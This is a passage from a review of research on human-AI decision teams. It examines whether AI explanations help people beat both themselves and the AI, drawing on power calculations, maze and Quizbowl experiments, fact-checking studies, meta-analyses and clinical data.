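Alufaisan and colleagues' reoffending task comes closest to separating the effect of the smaller accuracy gap from that of the stronger baseline, because its gap was fairly small and its baseline was a bare recommendation. But their explanations did not help significantly in the income task either, where the gap was larger, so the explanations themselves may have been weak. A clean test would use the same items and explanations and vary the accuracy gap and the baseline separately.

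In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), 24 of the 80 people (30%) who saw only the AI's prediction, without a confidence score, were more accurate than the AI. The share was similar among people who also saw a neutral explanation from a language model, and lower among those who saw one designed to persuade. This analysis was exploratory, but it suggests that the confidence score is not the only reason explanations fail to help.

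### The benefit that the matched experiment could have missed

A non-significant result may mean that explanations do not help, or that the experiment was too small to detect a benefit. *Unjustified Sample Sizes and Generalizations in Explainable AI Research* (2023) examined 126 quantitative user studies and found that 111 (88%) reported no power analysis, the usual way to work out how many participants a study needs to detect an effect of a given size.

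Bansal and colleagues published enough data on the beer reviews for us to do this calculation afterwards. The standard deviations, which measure how much individual scores varied, were 0.05 with only a confidence score and 0.06 when people also saw an explanation of the AI's top answer. With about 100 people in each group, the standard error of the difference is:

√(0.05²/100 + 0.06²/100) ≈ 0.0078, or about 0.8 percentage points

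The true difference has to be about 2.8 standard errors for an 80% chance of a significant result at the usual 5% level. That is 2.2 points, or about one extra correct review out of 50.

| True benefit of explanations | Extra correct reviews out of 50 | Chance of a significant result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 0.5 | 25% |
| 2 points | 1 | 73% |
| 3 points | 1.5 | 97% |

These chances are slightly too high because Bansal and colleagues used a stricter threshold to correct for multiple comparisons. They would probably have missed a one-point benefit, which would still matter in some settings. Going from 89% to 90% accuracy, for example, removes one error in eleven.

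The power calculation estimates how large an effect the experiment could detect, but the confidence interval also takes the observed results into account. For the beer reviews, the interval calculated earlier runs from a loss of about 2.6 points to a gain of about 0.6, so even a one-point benefit from explaining the top answer looks unlikely.

The evidence from the other two tasks is weaker, and Bansal and colleagues did not report standard deviations for them. On book reviews, people with explanations were slightly more accurate (z = 1.23). If the standard error was the same as for beer reviews, the difference was about one point, with an interval from a loss of about 0.6 points to a gain of about 2.5. A two-point benefit is therefore still plausible.

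Each person answered only 20 admission questions, so individual scores would vary a lot by chance. At 70% accuracy, chance alone would give a standard deviation of about ten points, and the experiment would have an 80% chance of detecting a true benefit only if it were about four points or more. Differences in ability would raise that minimum. The experiment was therefore least informative about the hardest task, where a good explanation might have been most useful.

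To show that explanations make no meaningful difference, researchers would need to decide in advance which differences are too small to matter, then show that the whole confidence interval lies within that range. Bansal and colleagues did not attempt this and reported only that they saw no significant improvement.

Explanations may have small benefits. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found that the odds of a correct decision were about 16% higher when the AI's advice came with a written explanation (95% confidence interval 0% to 33%). That would raise a person's accuracy from 75% to about 78%, or from 89% to about 90%. People judging beer reviews in Bansal and colleagues' experiment were right 89% of the time, and the experiment would probably have missed such a small rise. The 2026 study found no evidence that the explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong, so deference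 may have caused this gain too.

### Equal accuracy with different errors

An experiment with equally accurate people and AI, a baseline without explanations and thousands of participants could still be a poor test if the people and the AI made the same mistakes. People would then have few chances to correct the AI, however good its explanations were. Bansal and colleagues acknowledge that comparable accuracy "does not guarantee complementary partners".

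Hemmer and colleagues use the term *complementarity potential* for how much a team could improve on its more accurate partner. In their example of 25 cases, the more accurate partner is the AI, which makes 13 errors, so the potential is 13. A team that makes 9 errors has achieved 4 of that 13, or 31%.

Hemmer and colleagues trace this potential to two differences between people and AI. People and AI may have different information, such as when a doctor can talk to the patient but the AI sees only a scan. They may also have different capabilities, so that they process the same information differently and fail on different cases. The researchers ran an experiment on each difference.

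In the first, 101 people estimated the prices of 15 houses, saw an AI's estimate and then gave a final figure. Everyone saw facts such as the size and location, but 48 participants also saw a photograph, which the AI did not have.

| Average error | Without photograph | With photograph |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | $251,282 | $200,510 |
| AI alone | $163,080 | $163,080 |
| Team | $160,095 | $148,009 |

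Only the teams with photographs were significantly more accurate than the AI. The photographs increased the potential gain from people's own estimates, and people with photographs achieved 45% of that potential, compared with 34% for people without them. Even with photographs, unaided people were much less accurate than the AI, so matched accuracy is not necessary for complementary performance.

The second experiment shows that matched accuracy is not enough for a large gain either. In it, 144 people identified objects in 15 distorted images with help from one of two AIs. Hemmer and colleagues trained one AI in the ordinary way and the other to do better on images that people found hard. They then chose test images on which both AIs made the same number of errors.

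| Error rate | Ordinary AI | Complementary AI |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 30.0% | 29.5% |
| AI alone | 26.7% | 26.7% |
| Both wrong | 20.3% | 1.9% |
| Team | 24.7% | 14.6% |

The accuracy gap was about three points in both groups, and neither group saw explanations, but teams with the complementary AI had an error rate ten points lower. Two experiments with matched accuracy could therefore get very different results just because human and AI errors overlapped more in one than in the other. Researchers who did not measure this overlap might wrongly credit or blame the explanations.

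However, complementary training made the AI less accurate on the full set of test images, where it was wrong 33.8% of the time, compared with 26.7% for the ordinary AI. The two had equal accuracy in the experiment only because Hemmer and colleagues selected the images, so this design is open to the same objection as other matched experiments. Each AI also made only four mistakes on the 15 images.

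Amin and colleagues' theoretical model suggests that when a person and an AI share little information, the team can outperform both of them across a wide range of AI accuracy, until the AI becomes so accurate that it would do better alone. When they share a moderate amount, the team can outperform both only if the AI is neither too weak nor too strong, and this range narrows as they share more. The same accuracy gap between person and AI could therefore let a team outperform both in one task but not in another.

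People and AI can be similarly accurate but make different mistakes, so each could correct some of the other's. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) reports that committees of people judged 62.5% of items correctly and a language model 65.3%. Choosing the correct judgment whenever either was right would have given 78.0%. The AI's help raised or lowered people's accuracy by only a few points, so they missed most of this possible gain.

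In a 2024 paper, Guo and colleagues calculated how well a rational decision-maker could do by choosing between people's answers and the AI's. On Lai and Tan's hotel reviews, this decision-maker would barely outperform the AI alone, so Guo and colleagues considered that experiment poorly suited to studying whether people and AI together can outperform either alone. On the admission questions, there was substantial room for improvement, but the teams of people and AI achieved only a small part of it.

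People relied on the AI somewhat too much on the admission questions, but this reduced their accuracy only a little. Most of the loss came from choosing the wrong questions on which to accept its advice, and explanations did not significantly reduce that loss. Guo and colleagues suggest that explanations should help people tell when the AI is likely to succeed and when it is likely to fail, instead of only describing how it reached its answer.

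## The case that explanations help when they make an answer easy to check

Most explanations in the early experiments showed what had influenced the AI, such as the words that counted most in a review or the facts that raised a defendant's risk. Fok and Weld, in a paper first posted in May 2023, argue that this rarely helps someone deciding a single case, who needs to know whether the answer is right. In their view, an explanation can lead to complementary performance only to the extent that it lets the person verify the AI's answer, and it is most useful when verifying takes much less effort than solving the problem.

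### Paths through mazes and words in reviews

Suppose the question is whether a maze has a route from the entrance to the exit, and the AI answers yes. Someone who sees only this answer must trust it, ignore it or solve the maze. If the AI also draws its route, the person can follow the line and check whether it crosses a wall. A route that crosses no walls proves that the answer is right.

Highlighting words in a review doesn't show that the AI's answer is correct. To check the answer, the reader still has to read the rest of the review, which is as much work as doing the task without the AI. Fok and Weld say this is why highlights were no more useful than a confidence score in Bansal and colleagues' experiment. But highlighting can work well when someone asks a factual question and the AI highlights the sentence in a trusted source that answers it, because that sentence is enough to check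 the answer.

Fok and Weld compare the maze to NP-complete problems. The number of steps needed to solve one of these problems probably grows exponentially with its size, while the number needed to check a proposed solution grows much more slowly. Sudoku is a familiar example, since a large grid is hard to fill in but easy to check once finished. The comparison is loose, because a computer can search an ordinary maze quickly, but a person takes far longer to find a route through a large maze than to check one.

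Even the maze allows only *one-sided verification*. A valid route proves that the answer is "yes", but a route that goes through a wall does not prove that the answer is "no", because there may be another route. An AI that answers "no" has no route to draw. The drawing therefore lets people confirm some right answers quickly, but they must solve the other mazes themselves.

An explanation can also make an answer easier to check even if it doesn't let the person check it fully. Fok and Weld expect that a drawing of 90% of the route would often be enough. They expect a drawing not to be enough if the question is which of three exits has the shortest route and the AI draws only the route to the exit it recommends. The person can see that this route is valid but cannot tell whether another exit is closer. Drawing the shortest route to each exit should solve the problem.

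The person also has to know enough to recognise a right answer. Fok and Weld draw on work by the psychologists Patrick Laughlin and Alan Ellis, who showed in 1986 that a group working on mathematical problems needs only one member with the right answer, as long as that member can demonstrate it to the others. Nobody can demonstrate in this way that a defendant will reoffend, because the outcome depends partly on things that have not happened yet. An explanation therefore cannot let a judge verify the prediction, however well it describes the model.

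### How inspecting the AI's reasoning can mislead

People might still catch an AI's mistakes by looking for bad reasoning in its explanations. If an AI diagnoses lung cancer and highlights a mark outside the lung, a doctor has good reason to doubt the diagnosis. Fok and Weld accept that such explanations sometimes help, but give two reasons why looking for bad reasoning usually fails.

An AI's reasoning can be plausible but wrong. For example, the AI may call a beer review positive and highlight real praise in it, even though the review is negative overall. Nothing in the explanation looks wrong, so the reader accepts the mistake.

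The AI can also be right for the wrong reason. A doctor who sees the mark outside the lung may reject the diagnosis even though the patient has cancer. A more careful doctor would treat the diagnosis as unproven and read the scan from scratch, so the AI would save no time.

Much research on explanations has aimed for faithfulness, meaning that the explanation accurately describes how the model reached its answer. Fok and Weld consider this largely irrelevant to a single decision. If an AI picked a maze exit by some obscure method and drew the route afterwards, the route would be just as easy to check. A complete list of the weights in a large linear model would be perfectly faithful, but nobody could use it to check an answer.

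### How a weak AI can help

Verification can improve decisions even when the AI is much less accurate than the person. In Fok and Weld's example, two people called Avery and Blake sort images into 1,000 categories. Avery is right 80% of the time alone and Blake 50%, while the AI is right only 10% of the time. Its explanations are so good that both people can always tell whether its answer is right. They accept the right answers and work out the rest themselves:

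Avery: 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.80 = 0.82

Blake: 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.50 = 0.55

Deference could not have produced these gains. Taking the AI's answer in a random tenth of cases would lower Avery's accuracy from 80% to 73% and Blake's from 50% to 46%, by the formula h + d·(p − h), and taking it more often would lower both further. With an AI this weak, people can become more accurate only by telling its right answers from its wrong ones.

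The gain is the share of cases in which the AI is right and the person alone would have been wrong, which is 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.02 for Avery and 0.10 × 0.50 = 0.05 for Blake. Both reach the perfect chooser's score.

The gain in this example depends heavily on perfect checking because nine of every ten AI answers are wrong. If Avery accepted every right answer but also a random 2.8% of the wrong ones, the whole gain would disappear. Blake's gain would disappear at about 11%. Careless checking would do much less damage if the AI were right 80% of the time, like Avery. Avery would then outperform the AI by accepting all its right answers, rejecting any of its wrong ones, and solving some of the rejected cases correctly. An explanation that is only fairly easy to check is therefore much more useful with a good AI than with a poor one.

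### The maze experiments

Fok and Weld took their maze example from *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023), which reported five studies with 731 crowdworkers. Participants had to find which of a maze's four possible exits connected to the start. A simulated AI recommended an exit and was right on 80% of the mazes. In pilot studies, unaided people were right 83.5% of the time, so copying the AI would not have improved their accuracy on average.

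Vasconcelos and colleagues start from the idea that people choose, perhaps unconsciously, between relying on the AI, which takes almost no effort, and engaging with the task. Engaging means solving the problem or checking the AI's answer, which takes more effort but catches mistakes that people would otherwise accept. An explanation should therefore reduce overreliance when it makes engaging much easier, and so should a larger reward for being right.

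On this account, many earlier explanations failed because checking them took about as much effort as doing the task. In a food task, for example, judging a list of ingredients is about as hard as judging the plate of food itself. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that Bansal and colleagues' review task was too easy for explanations to save much work, and that the arguments for the law school admission questions were too hard to follow.

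To vary the difficulty of the task, they used grids of 10 × 10, 25 × 25 and 50 × 50 squares. They also varied how hard the explanation was to check:

- Written directions listed every step, such as "left, left, up, right", and people had to trace them on the maze.
- A highlighted path showed the AI's whole route on the maze.
- An incomplete path stopped where the AI's route hit a wall.
- A two-colour path turned blue after crossing a wall.

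The table gives the statistical models' estimates of how much overreliance fell. These appear to be in log-odds, since some of the paper's other estimates are too large to be differences in percentages.

| Change | Maze | Reduction in overreliance (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Adding a highlighted path | Easy | 0.16 (−1.68 to 2.17) |
| Adding a highlighted path | Medium | 0.92 (−0.31 to 2.08) |
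| Adding a highlighted path | Hard | 1.74 (0.89 to 2.76) |
| Highlighted path instead of written directions | Medium | 1.63 (0.56 to 2.78) |
| Highlighted path instead of written directions | Hard | 1.63 (0.69 to 2.57) |
| Bonus of 50 cents per maze instead of 1 cent | Hard | 0.93 (0.41 to 1.46) |

If these are log-odds, people in the hard mazes had about 5.7 times the odds of accepting a wrong answer when they saw no path as when they saw one. Written directions made no detectable difference compared with a recommendation alone at any level of difficulty. They also did not make people more trusting, whereas the random highlights in the hotel-review experiment did.

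The two-colour path reduced overreliance to 0%. Only 15 people saw it, and each received three wrong recommendations, so the figure is based on 45 decisions. But it shows that people will reject a wrong answer almost every time if the mistake is obvious enough.

The last study measured how much people valued the explanations. Participants chose repeatedly between a maze that paid 100 credits and came with only a recommendation, and one that paid fewer credits but came with an explanation. They gave up more credits for explanations that saved them more work. They gave up about 17 more for a highlighted path in medium mazes than in easy ones, and about 19 more for a highlighted path than for written directions.

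These results support the claim that easier checking reduces overreliance. The claim that explanations help only when the task is hard is less well supported. Vasconcelos and colleagues also predicted a reduction in medium mazes but did not find one, and they suggested that those mazes had not been hard enough. But the interval for medium mazes overlaps heavily with the one for hard mazes, and the interval for easy mazes is wide enough to include a large benefit. The researchers analysed the hard mazes separately, so they did not directly test whether the effect grew with difficulty.

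It is also unclear whether the teams achieved complementary performance. In an exploratory analysis, people were more accurate on the hard mazes with a highlighted path than with a recommendation alone. Vasconcelos and colleagues do not claim that these teams beat the AI's 80%, and no group did the main task unaided. The 83.5% from the pilots is an average across all three levels of difficulty, so people alone may have done worse than the AI on hard mazes. Fok and Weld still count the study as a case of complementary performance.

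People who accepted every right recommendation, rejected every wrong one and then guessed among the three remaining exits would be right about 87% of the time, compared with 80% for the AI alone. This was possible in the experiment because the AI's path crossed a wall whenever its answer was wrong and never when it was right. The experiment therefore removed both problems that Fok and Weld describe, since nobody saw a plausible path to a wrong exit or a faulty path to the right one. Explanations from real systems would rarely separate right answers from wrong ones so reliably. In *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* (2023), an article from Stanford University's AI institute, Vasconcelos says that developers have few techniques for producing explanations that take much less work to check than doing the task by hand.

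### What the Quizbowl study measured

Fok and Weld also count Feng and Boyd-Graber's Quizbowl study as a case of complementary performance, even though both had co-authored the paper by Bansal and colleagues that listed it among studies that did not achieve it. The original study does not support either classification.

In Quizbowl, a question appears one word at a time, with the hardest clues first. Players can interrupt, or "buzz", as soon as they think they know the answer. A right answer earns ten points and a wrong one loses five, so a good player answers early but not recklessly. Feng and Boyd-Graber gave players a computer teammate that updated its guesses every four words. It could show its top ten guesses with scores, passages from the most relevant texts in its training data, and highlights on the words that linked the question to those texts. The researchers randomly switched each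 kind of help on or off, giving eight combinations, including no help.

The analysis covered 1,983 answers from 30 Quizbowl enthusiasts (the experts) and 600 from 30 crowdworkers (the novices). Highlights improved the experts' accuracy most and passages improved the novices' most, after adjusting for the player, the question and when the player buzzed. Experts gained more from seeing both together, but novices did not, perhaps because they had too much to read.

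One question described an essay whose author had refused to pay a poll tax because of the Mexican-American War. Three experts who saw a passage about Henry David Thoreau's refusal answered "Civil Disobedience" before half the question had appeared. No expert without the passage got it right until 72% of the question was visible. This is close to what Fok and Weld mean by verification, since players could see that the passage matched the clues.

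The passages did not always persuade people to accept a correct guess. For another question, the computer correctly guessed Copernicus and showed a passage that strongly supported this answer, but three experts rejected the guess. The passage said that a preface to his book "was not actually by him", and Feng and Boyd-Graber thought that the word "not" had confused the experts.

Novices relied on the computer too readily. They buzzed much later than experts without help but at about the same point with it, even though they were less accurate. With help, experts gave more right answers early without buzzing significantly more aggressively. The experts' results are therefore harder to explain by deference, and suggest that the same passage is easier to verify for someone who knows the subject.

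Complementary performance would also require the players to beat the computer, whose accuracy on these questions is unknown. The computer could not have played alone in this study, because it only produced guesses and people decided when to buzz. The study therefore shows augmentation but not complementary performance. A reanalysis could test whether players beat the computer by comparing each player's answer with the computer's top guess at the moment of the buzz.

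Fok and Weld have few successes to support their theory. Their table of past research has 29 entries, and they count five as cases where explanations helped produce complementary performance. Two of those five are the Quizbowl and maze studies, and neither reports the comparison needed to show that explanations helped in this way.

### Rating verifiability before the results are known

The theory that explanations help when they make an answer easy to check is informative only if someone can judge how easy the answer is to check without knowing whether the explanation helped. Fok and Weld offer no scale for this. They sorted the studies after the results were in, and they could not have done so by type of explanation alone. Both their failures and their successes include written arguments about multiple-choice questions on long texts, though the successful version was interactive.

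Vasconcelos and colleagues did better, because they themselves varied how hard it was to check the AI's answers and preregistered most of their predictions. But they had first tried the idea in two studies where people answered questions about Wikipedia articles. The AI highlighted the exact words that contained its answer, much like the highlighted sentence that Fok and Weld describe as easy to verify. The effects did not look large, so they stopped early and switched to mazes.

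The researchers later concluded that even the hard version, with five paragraphs instead of one, was too easy. In one of the studies, 17 of the 57 people who saw only the AI's answer to hard questions said they had skimmed, scanned or searched the text. The conclusion is reasonable, but the researchers reached it after seeing the results. If researchers can always say that a task was too easy or an explanation too hard to check, no failed experiment can count against the theory.

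A simple remedy would be to time one group of people solving problems and another checking answers with an explanation, then use the ratio of the two times to predict the results of a separate experiment. Asking people how easy an explanation is to check would be less reliable. In a sleep-diagnostics experiment reported in *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025), every participant said that explanations helped them validate the AI's output, and one said the work had gone much faster, but the phases with explanations took about twice as long on average as those without.

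Guo and colleagues (2025) propose a more direct way to rate explanations. Researchers would first test people without explanations, then choose the explanations that add the most to what those people already know. When they applied this method to past data on judging the sentiment of reviews, none of the explanations added much, so it was unsurprising that they hadn't improved people's judgments. The method measures how much new information people could get from an explanation, not how easily they could check it.

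*Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) proposes a way to measure whether a language model's justification helps people judge if an answer is correct. In its tests, rewriting the model's justifications could improve their scores, but only when the rewrite added relevant outside information. This score is close to the result that the theory is supposed to predict, so it doesn't test the theory by itself. Researchers could test the theory by scoring explanations with one group of people and using those scores to predict how much the explanations would help another group.

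### Evidence instead of verdicts

The theory also predicts that someone checking a factual claim will do better with the relevant sources, which they can read and judge, than with an AI's argument for its own conclusion. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) compared the two in a task where people checked AI-generated answers against a PDF document. Some participants had only the document, some also saw passages that a search tool had retrieved from it, and others saw an explanation written by a language model. Both kinds of help made checking more efficient, but people who saw the explanations relied more on the AI's answers and were worse at spotting wrong ones. The retrieved passages were a good compromise for simple checks, though the whole document may have been better for more complex ones.

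*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) reports a more detailed test at Google DeepMind. Crowdworkers judged whether sentences written by Google's Gemini model were accurate. An AI assistant split each sentence into claims, searched the web, picked out quotations, wrote its reasoning and gave a verdict, along with a confidence score based on how often it reached the same verdict in repeated attempts. Over all 1,918 sentences, the assistant was right 87.7% of the time and individual raters 75.1%.

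The main comparison used the 280 sentences on which the AI was least confident. The AI was right on 60.5% of them, compared with about 69% for unaided raters, so deferring to it at random would have lowered the raters' scores. The researchers assigned raters to ten groups of about 72 people each. One group had no help, and the other nine saw different parts of the assistant's output.

| What raters saw | Accuracy when the AI's verdict was right | Accuracy when it was wrong |
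|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Search results, quotations, reasoning and verdicts | 86% | Significantly lower than with no help |

Raters who saw only the search results and quotations were right 73.3% of the time overall, more often than the AI and significantly more often than unaided raters (p = 0.023). Also seeing the reasoning and verdicts helped raters more when the AI was right but misled them when it was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled. Another group saw one argument that the sentence was accurate and one that it was not, which neither helped when the AI was right nor hurt when it was wrong.

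Jain and colleagues suggest that the quotations may be sound even when the AI draws the wrong conclusion from them. A rater who reads only the quotations can then reach the right answer, while one who also reads the AI's reasoning may make the same mistake as the AI. This fits Fok and Weld's theory well, although the raters who did best were checking the original sentence and had no AI recommendation to accept or reject.

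The researchers then combined people and AI across the full set, using the AI's verdict when it was confident and a majority vote of raters when it was not. This method was 89.3% accurate with unaided raters and 91.3% with raters who saw the search results and quotations, compared with 87.7% for the AI alone. Some of the two-point difference may come from practice, because the researchers collected the assisted ratings later and many of those raters could have taken part before. In an even later third round, the same method reached 90.3% with unaided raters.

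By that round, raters had become much better at the task, with an unaided accuracy of 82.7% on the full set. On the sentences where the AI was unsure, showing them search results and quotations no longer made a significant difference (p = 0.647). Showing them everything, including the AI's reasoning, verdicts and confidence, now made them significantly less accurate than they were on their own.

Jain and colleagues conclude that help has to change as people gain skill. This is consistent with the idea that people weigh the effort of checking an answer, because someone who has learned to find good sources quickly saves less effort when the AI finds them. The earlier benefit could also have been due to chance. It was the only significant one among nine comparisons with unaided raters, and its p-value of 0.023 would not survive a standard correction for nine comparisons. The third round had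 about 470 people per group, over six times as many as the second, so it should have been better able to detect a benefit of the same size. Repeating the experiment with new raters would help show which explanation is right, though professional fact-checkers might respond differently from either group of crowdworkers.

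## What pooled and recent studies show about explanations and relative accuracy

Many experiments were too small to detect a modest benefit from explanations. A meta-analysis can detect smaller effects by averaging the results of many studies. Because the studies use different scoring methods, researchers first convert each result to a standardised effect size. This is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation of individual scores. If the standard deviation is ten percentage points, an effect of 0.5 is a difference of five percentage points.

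### The average effect of adding an explanation

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) is the largest analysis of explanations so far and pooled 27 articles on classification tasks. An earlier analysis, *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues, 2022), covered only nine.

| Explained AI advice compared with | Analysis | Effect on accuracy | 95% interval |
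|---|---|---|---|
| No help | Schemmer and colleagues | 0.59 | 0.39 to 0.79 |
| No help | Haag | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
| Unexplained advice | Schemmer and colleagues | 0.07 | −0.15 to 0.30 |
| Unexplained advice | Haag | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |

The two analyses agree closely. People with explained advice did much better than people without help, but only slightly better than people who had the advice without the explanation. Most of the improvement seems to come from the advice itself, though we can't simply subtract one effect from the other because the two comparisons use different sets of experiments.

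The average effect that Haag found, 0.09, is a gain of 0.9 points when scores have a standard deviation of ten points. The heatmap in Lai and Tan's hotel-review experiment added 10.6 points. Chance alone would give scores on 20 reviews a standard deviation of about ten points, so the heatmap's effect was at most about 1.0, or roughly 11 times Haag's average.

Even 0.09 may be too high. Haag used a standard checklist for randomised trials to rate each study's risk of bias from problems such as unclear randomisation and selective reporting. Explanations had an effect of 0.28 in studies at high risk of bias, 0.11 in those with some concerns, and a non-significant 0.05 in those at low risk. Without the high-risk studies, the pooled effect was 0.07 and no longer significant (p = 0.06). The interval for the low-risk studies runs from −0.04 to 0.14, so a gain of about a point remains plausible.

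Haag concludes that the effect of explanations depends heavily on the setting. But after removing the five most unusual estimates, Haag still found an average effect of 0.10, and chance could explain most of the remaining variation. Removing extreme results always reduces variation, but this pattern suggests that explanations had a similarly small effect in most studies, with a few exceptions.

The type of explanation made no significant difference. The average effect was 0.11 for explanations that showed which facts or words mattered most, 0.07 for those that gave similar examples, and −0.02 for those that described what would have to change for the AI to give another answer.

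Schemmer and colleagues counted a confidence score as an explanation, while Haag counted it as part of unexplained advice. Everyone who had AI advice in Bansal and colleagues' matched-accuracy experiment saw a confidence score, so Schemmer and colleagues could use that experiment only to compare explained advice with no help.

Neither average shows whether explanations work by making people defer to the AI. If they do, they should help most when the AI is much more accurate than the person, so a small average benefit could reflect a moderate benefit in some studies and none in others. Haag could not test this because the articles reported too little about the AI's accuracy or because that accuracy varied too little across them.

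### Teams with a stronger or a weaker AI

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) examined relative accuracy and pooled 370 effects from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, the AI alone and the two together. In more than 95% of the human-AI systems, a person made the final decision.

| Experiments | Team compared with people alone | Team compared with the better of the two |
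|---|---|---|
| All | 0.64 | −0.23 |
| AI more accurate than people | 0.74 | −0.54 |
| People more accurate than the AI | Same comparison | 0.46 |

On average, AI advice improved people's performance, but people working with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone. This shortfall came from experiments in which the AI outperformed people. When people outperformed the AI, the combination did better than either alone.

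The results with a stronger AI are only weak evidence for deference. People who sometimes defer to the AI would end up between their own unaided accuracy and the AI's, but people who check its advice carefully and make some mistakes could end up there too.

When the AI was less accurate than the people it advised, the teams still improved by almost half a standard deviation. Taking the AI's answers at random would have made people worse, so they must have used its advice selectively, for example by taking it when they were unsure.

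Vaccaro and colleagues describe an experiment that shows this contrast. It used the same interface and the same AI accuracy for different tasks, including spotting fake hotel reviews and classifying photographs of birds.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

For the hotel reviews, people could have matched the team's score by taking the AI's answer at random in about 78% of cases. For the birds, any amount of random deference would have lowered people's accuracy below 81%, yet they reached 90%. Some participants also saw how accurate the AI was on similar items, which may have helped them choose.

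Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better than the AI at a task are also better at judging when to trust it. A stronger AI could also leave less room for improvement, but that does not obviously apply here. If people and the AI made errors independently, someone who picked the right answer whenever either had it would beat the more accurate of the two by about 15 percentage points on hotel reviews and 14 on birds. The room for improvement could still have differed if people and the AI made the same mistakes more often on one task than on the other.

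Neither explanations nor confidence scores made a significant difference to how well teams did, and Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers give these features less attention. However, deference could also produce a null result like this. An explanation that persuades people to follow the AI should raise accuracy when the AI is stronger and lower it when the AI is weaker, so the two effects would partly cancel in an average. Testing this would require estimating the effect of explanations separately for stronger and weaker AIs, but Vaccaro and colleagues say they had too few studies to detect interactions between factors like these.

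The pooled results also can't show that relative accuracy causes the difference between successful and unsuccessful teams, since nobody assigned the accuracy gaps at random. Tasks at which people beat the AI may differ from the others in other ways, such as the kind of material or how often the person and the AI make the same mistake. The birds and the hotel reviews differ at least in the kind of material, and Vaccaro and colleagues found that the type of data was related to how well teams did.

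Measurement error can also distort these gains. If unaided people happen to score badly in an experiment, it is more likely to count as one where the AI was stronger, and the team's gain over them looks larger than it is. The same error makes unaided people look too good in experiments where they count as stronger than the AI, so the gain of 0.46 in those experiments is probably an underestimate.

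A direct test would give people the same items, vary the AI's accuracy at random, and show explanations to half of the participants at each level of accuracy.

### When a team can beat both partners

The conditions for complementary performance that Campagner and colleagues derived in 2026 help explain why a stronger AI is harder to beat. In a two-option task where people always keep an answer that the AI agrees with, the team gains one correct answer over the AI for each justified rejection of the AI's answer and loses one for each unjustified rejection. The team therefore beats the AI only if people are right in more than half of their rejections.

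The same argument applies to whether the team beats the person, but with switches to the AI's answer instead of rejections. Campagner and colleagues also prove that meeting both conditions guarantees complementary performance. When the AI is more accurate than the person, only the condition on rejections matters, because a team that beats the AI also beats the person.

Their data from seven clinical studies show how this works. The last column, calculated from their published counts, covers cases where clinicians kept an answer the AI disagreed with.

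| Task | Clinicians alone | AI alone | Team | Rejections in which the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bleeding risk in endoscopy videos | 73% | 83% | 78% | 39% |
| Heart tracings | 59% | 70% | 66% | 41% |
| Knee scans | 76% | 80% | 77% | 46% |
| Small-bowel inflammation | 78% | 81% | 80% | 49% |
| Ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 59% |
| Colorectal lesions | 77% | 73% | 80% | 79% |
| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 83% |

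The AI outperformed people in the first four studies, and none of the human-AI teams beat the AI alone. Clinicians outperformed the AI in the other three, and all three teams did better than either the clinicians or the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues found the same pattern.

Counts from Campagner and colleagues suggest that, in the four failures, clinicians fell short of the AI mainly because they rejected so much good advice. Clinicians whose first answer was wrong kept it between 59% and 84% of the time when the AI was right, while those whose first answer was right kept it between 85% and 91% of the time when the AI was wrong. Campagner and colleagues call the failures a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting it, but the clinicians were correcting it often enough.

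A more accurate AI also makes the condition harder to meet. In the study of bleeding risk, the AI was wrong in only 32% of the cases where it first disagreed with a clinician. Clinicians were somewhat selective about when to keep their own answer, since the AI was wrong in 39% of those cases, but that figure had to exceed 50% for them to be more accurate than the AI. An explanation could help by showing people when they are likely to be right and the AI wrong. An explanation that only persuaded them to follow the AI could bring these teams closer to the AI's accuracy, but not above it.

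*Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (Ferrario, 2026) proves that if the final answer is always either the person's or the AI's, the team can never achieve complementarity, even if the person always chooses correctly. This seems to rule out complementarity in most assisted decisions, and it appears to contradict the clinical studies and about half of the theory above.

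The apparent contradiction comes from two different definitions. The usual one averages each partner's performance over all cases, then compares the team with the better average. Ferrario compares the team with the better answer in each case, then averages the results.

Suppose a person and an AI each judge the same two cases, and the person is right only on the first and the AI only on the second. Each has an accuracy of 50%, while a team that picks the right answer both times scores 100%. Under the usual definition, the team beats both partners by 50 points, but under Ferrario's it gains nothing, because one partner was already right in each case. The theorem follows because choosing between two answers can't produce one better than both.

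Ferrario's benchmark is therefore a team that always chooses the right answer when either the human or the AI gives it. None of the seven clinical teams reached it. To beat it, a team would have to find right answers that neither partner gave.

Whether averaging the person's and the AI's answers can pass the stricter test depends on the kind of answer. When people estimate a quantity such as a price, a figure between the two estimates can be closer to the truth than either. But if a person gives the correct diagnosis a 60% chance and the AI gives it 80%, no probability between the two is better than the AI's 80%. To do better, the team would have to become more confident than both, for instance because each has separate evidence for the same diagnosis.

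Ferrario considers both definitions legitimate but recommends the stricter one where individual errors matter, as in medical diagnosis. The usual definition fits the dispute about explanations better, because that dispute is about whether people choose well between their own judgment and the AI's. Under the stricter definition, a person who accepted every correct recommendation and rejected every incorrect one could still fail to achieve complementarity.

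### Explanations written by language models

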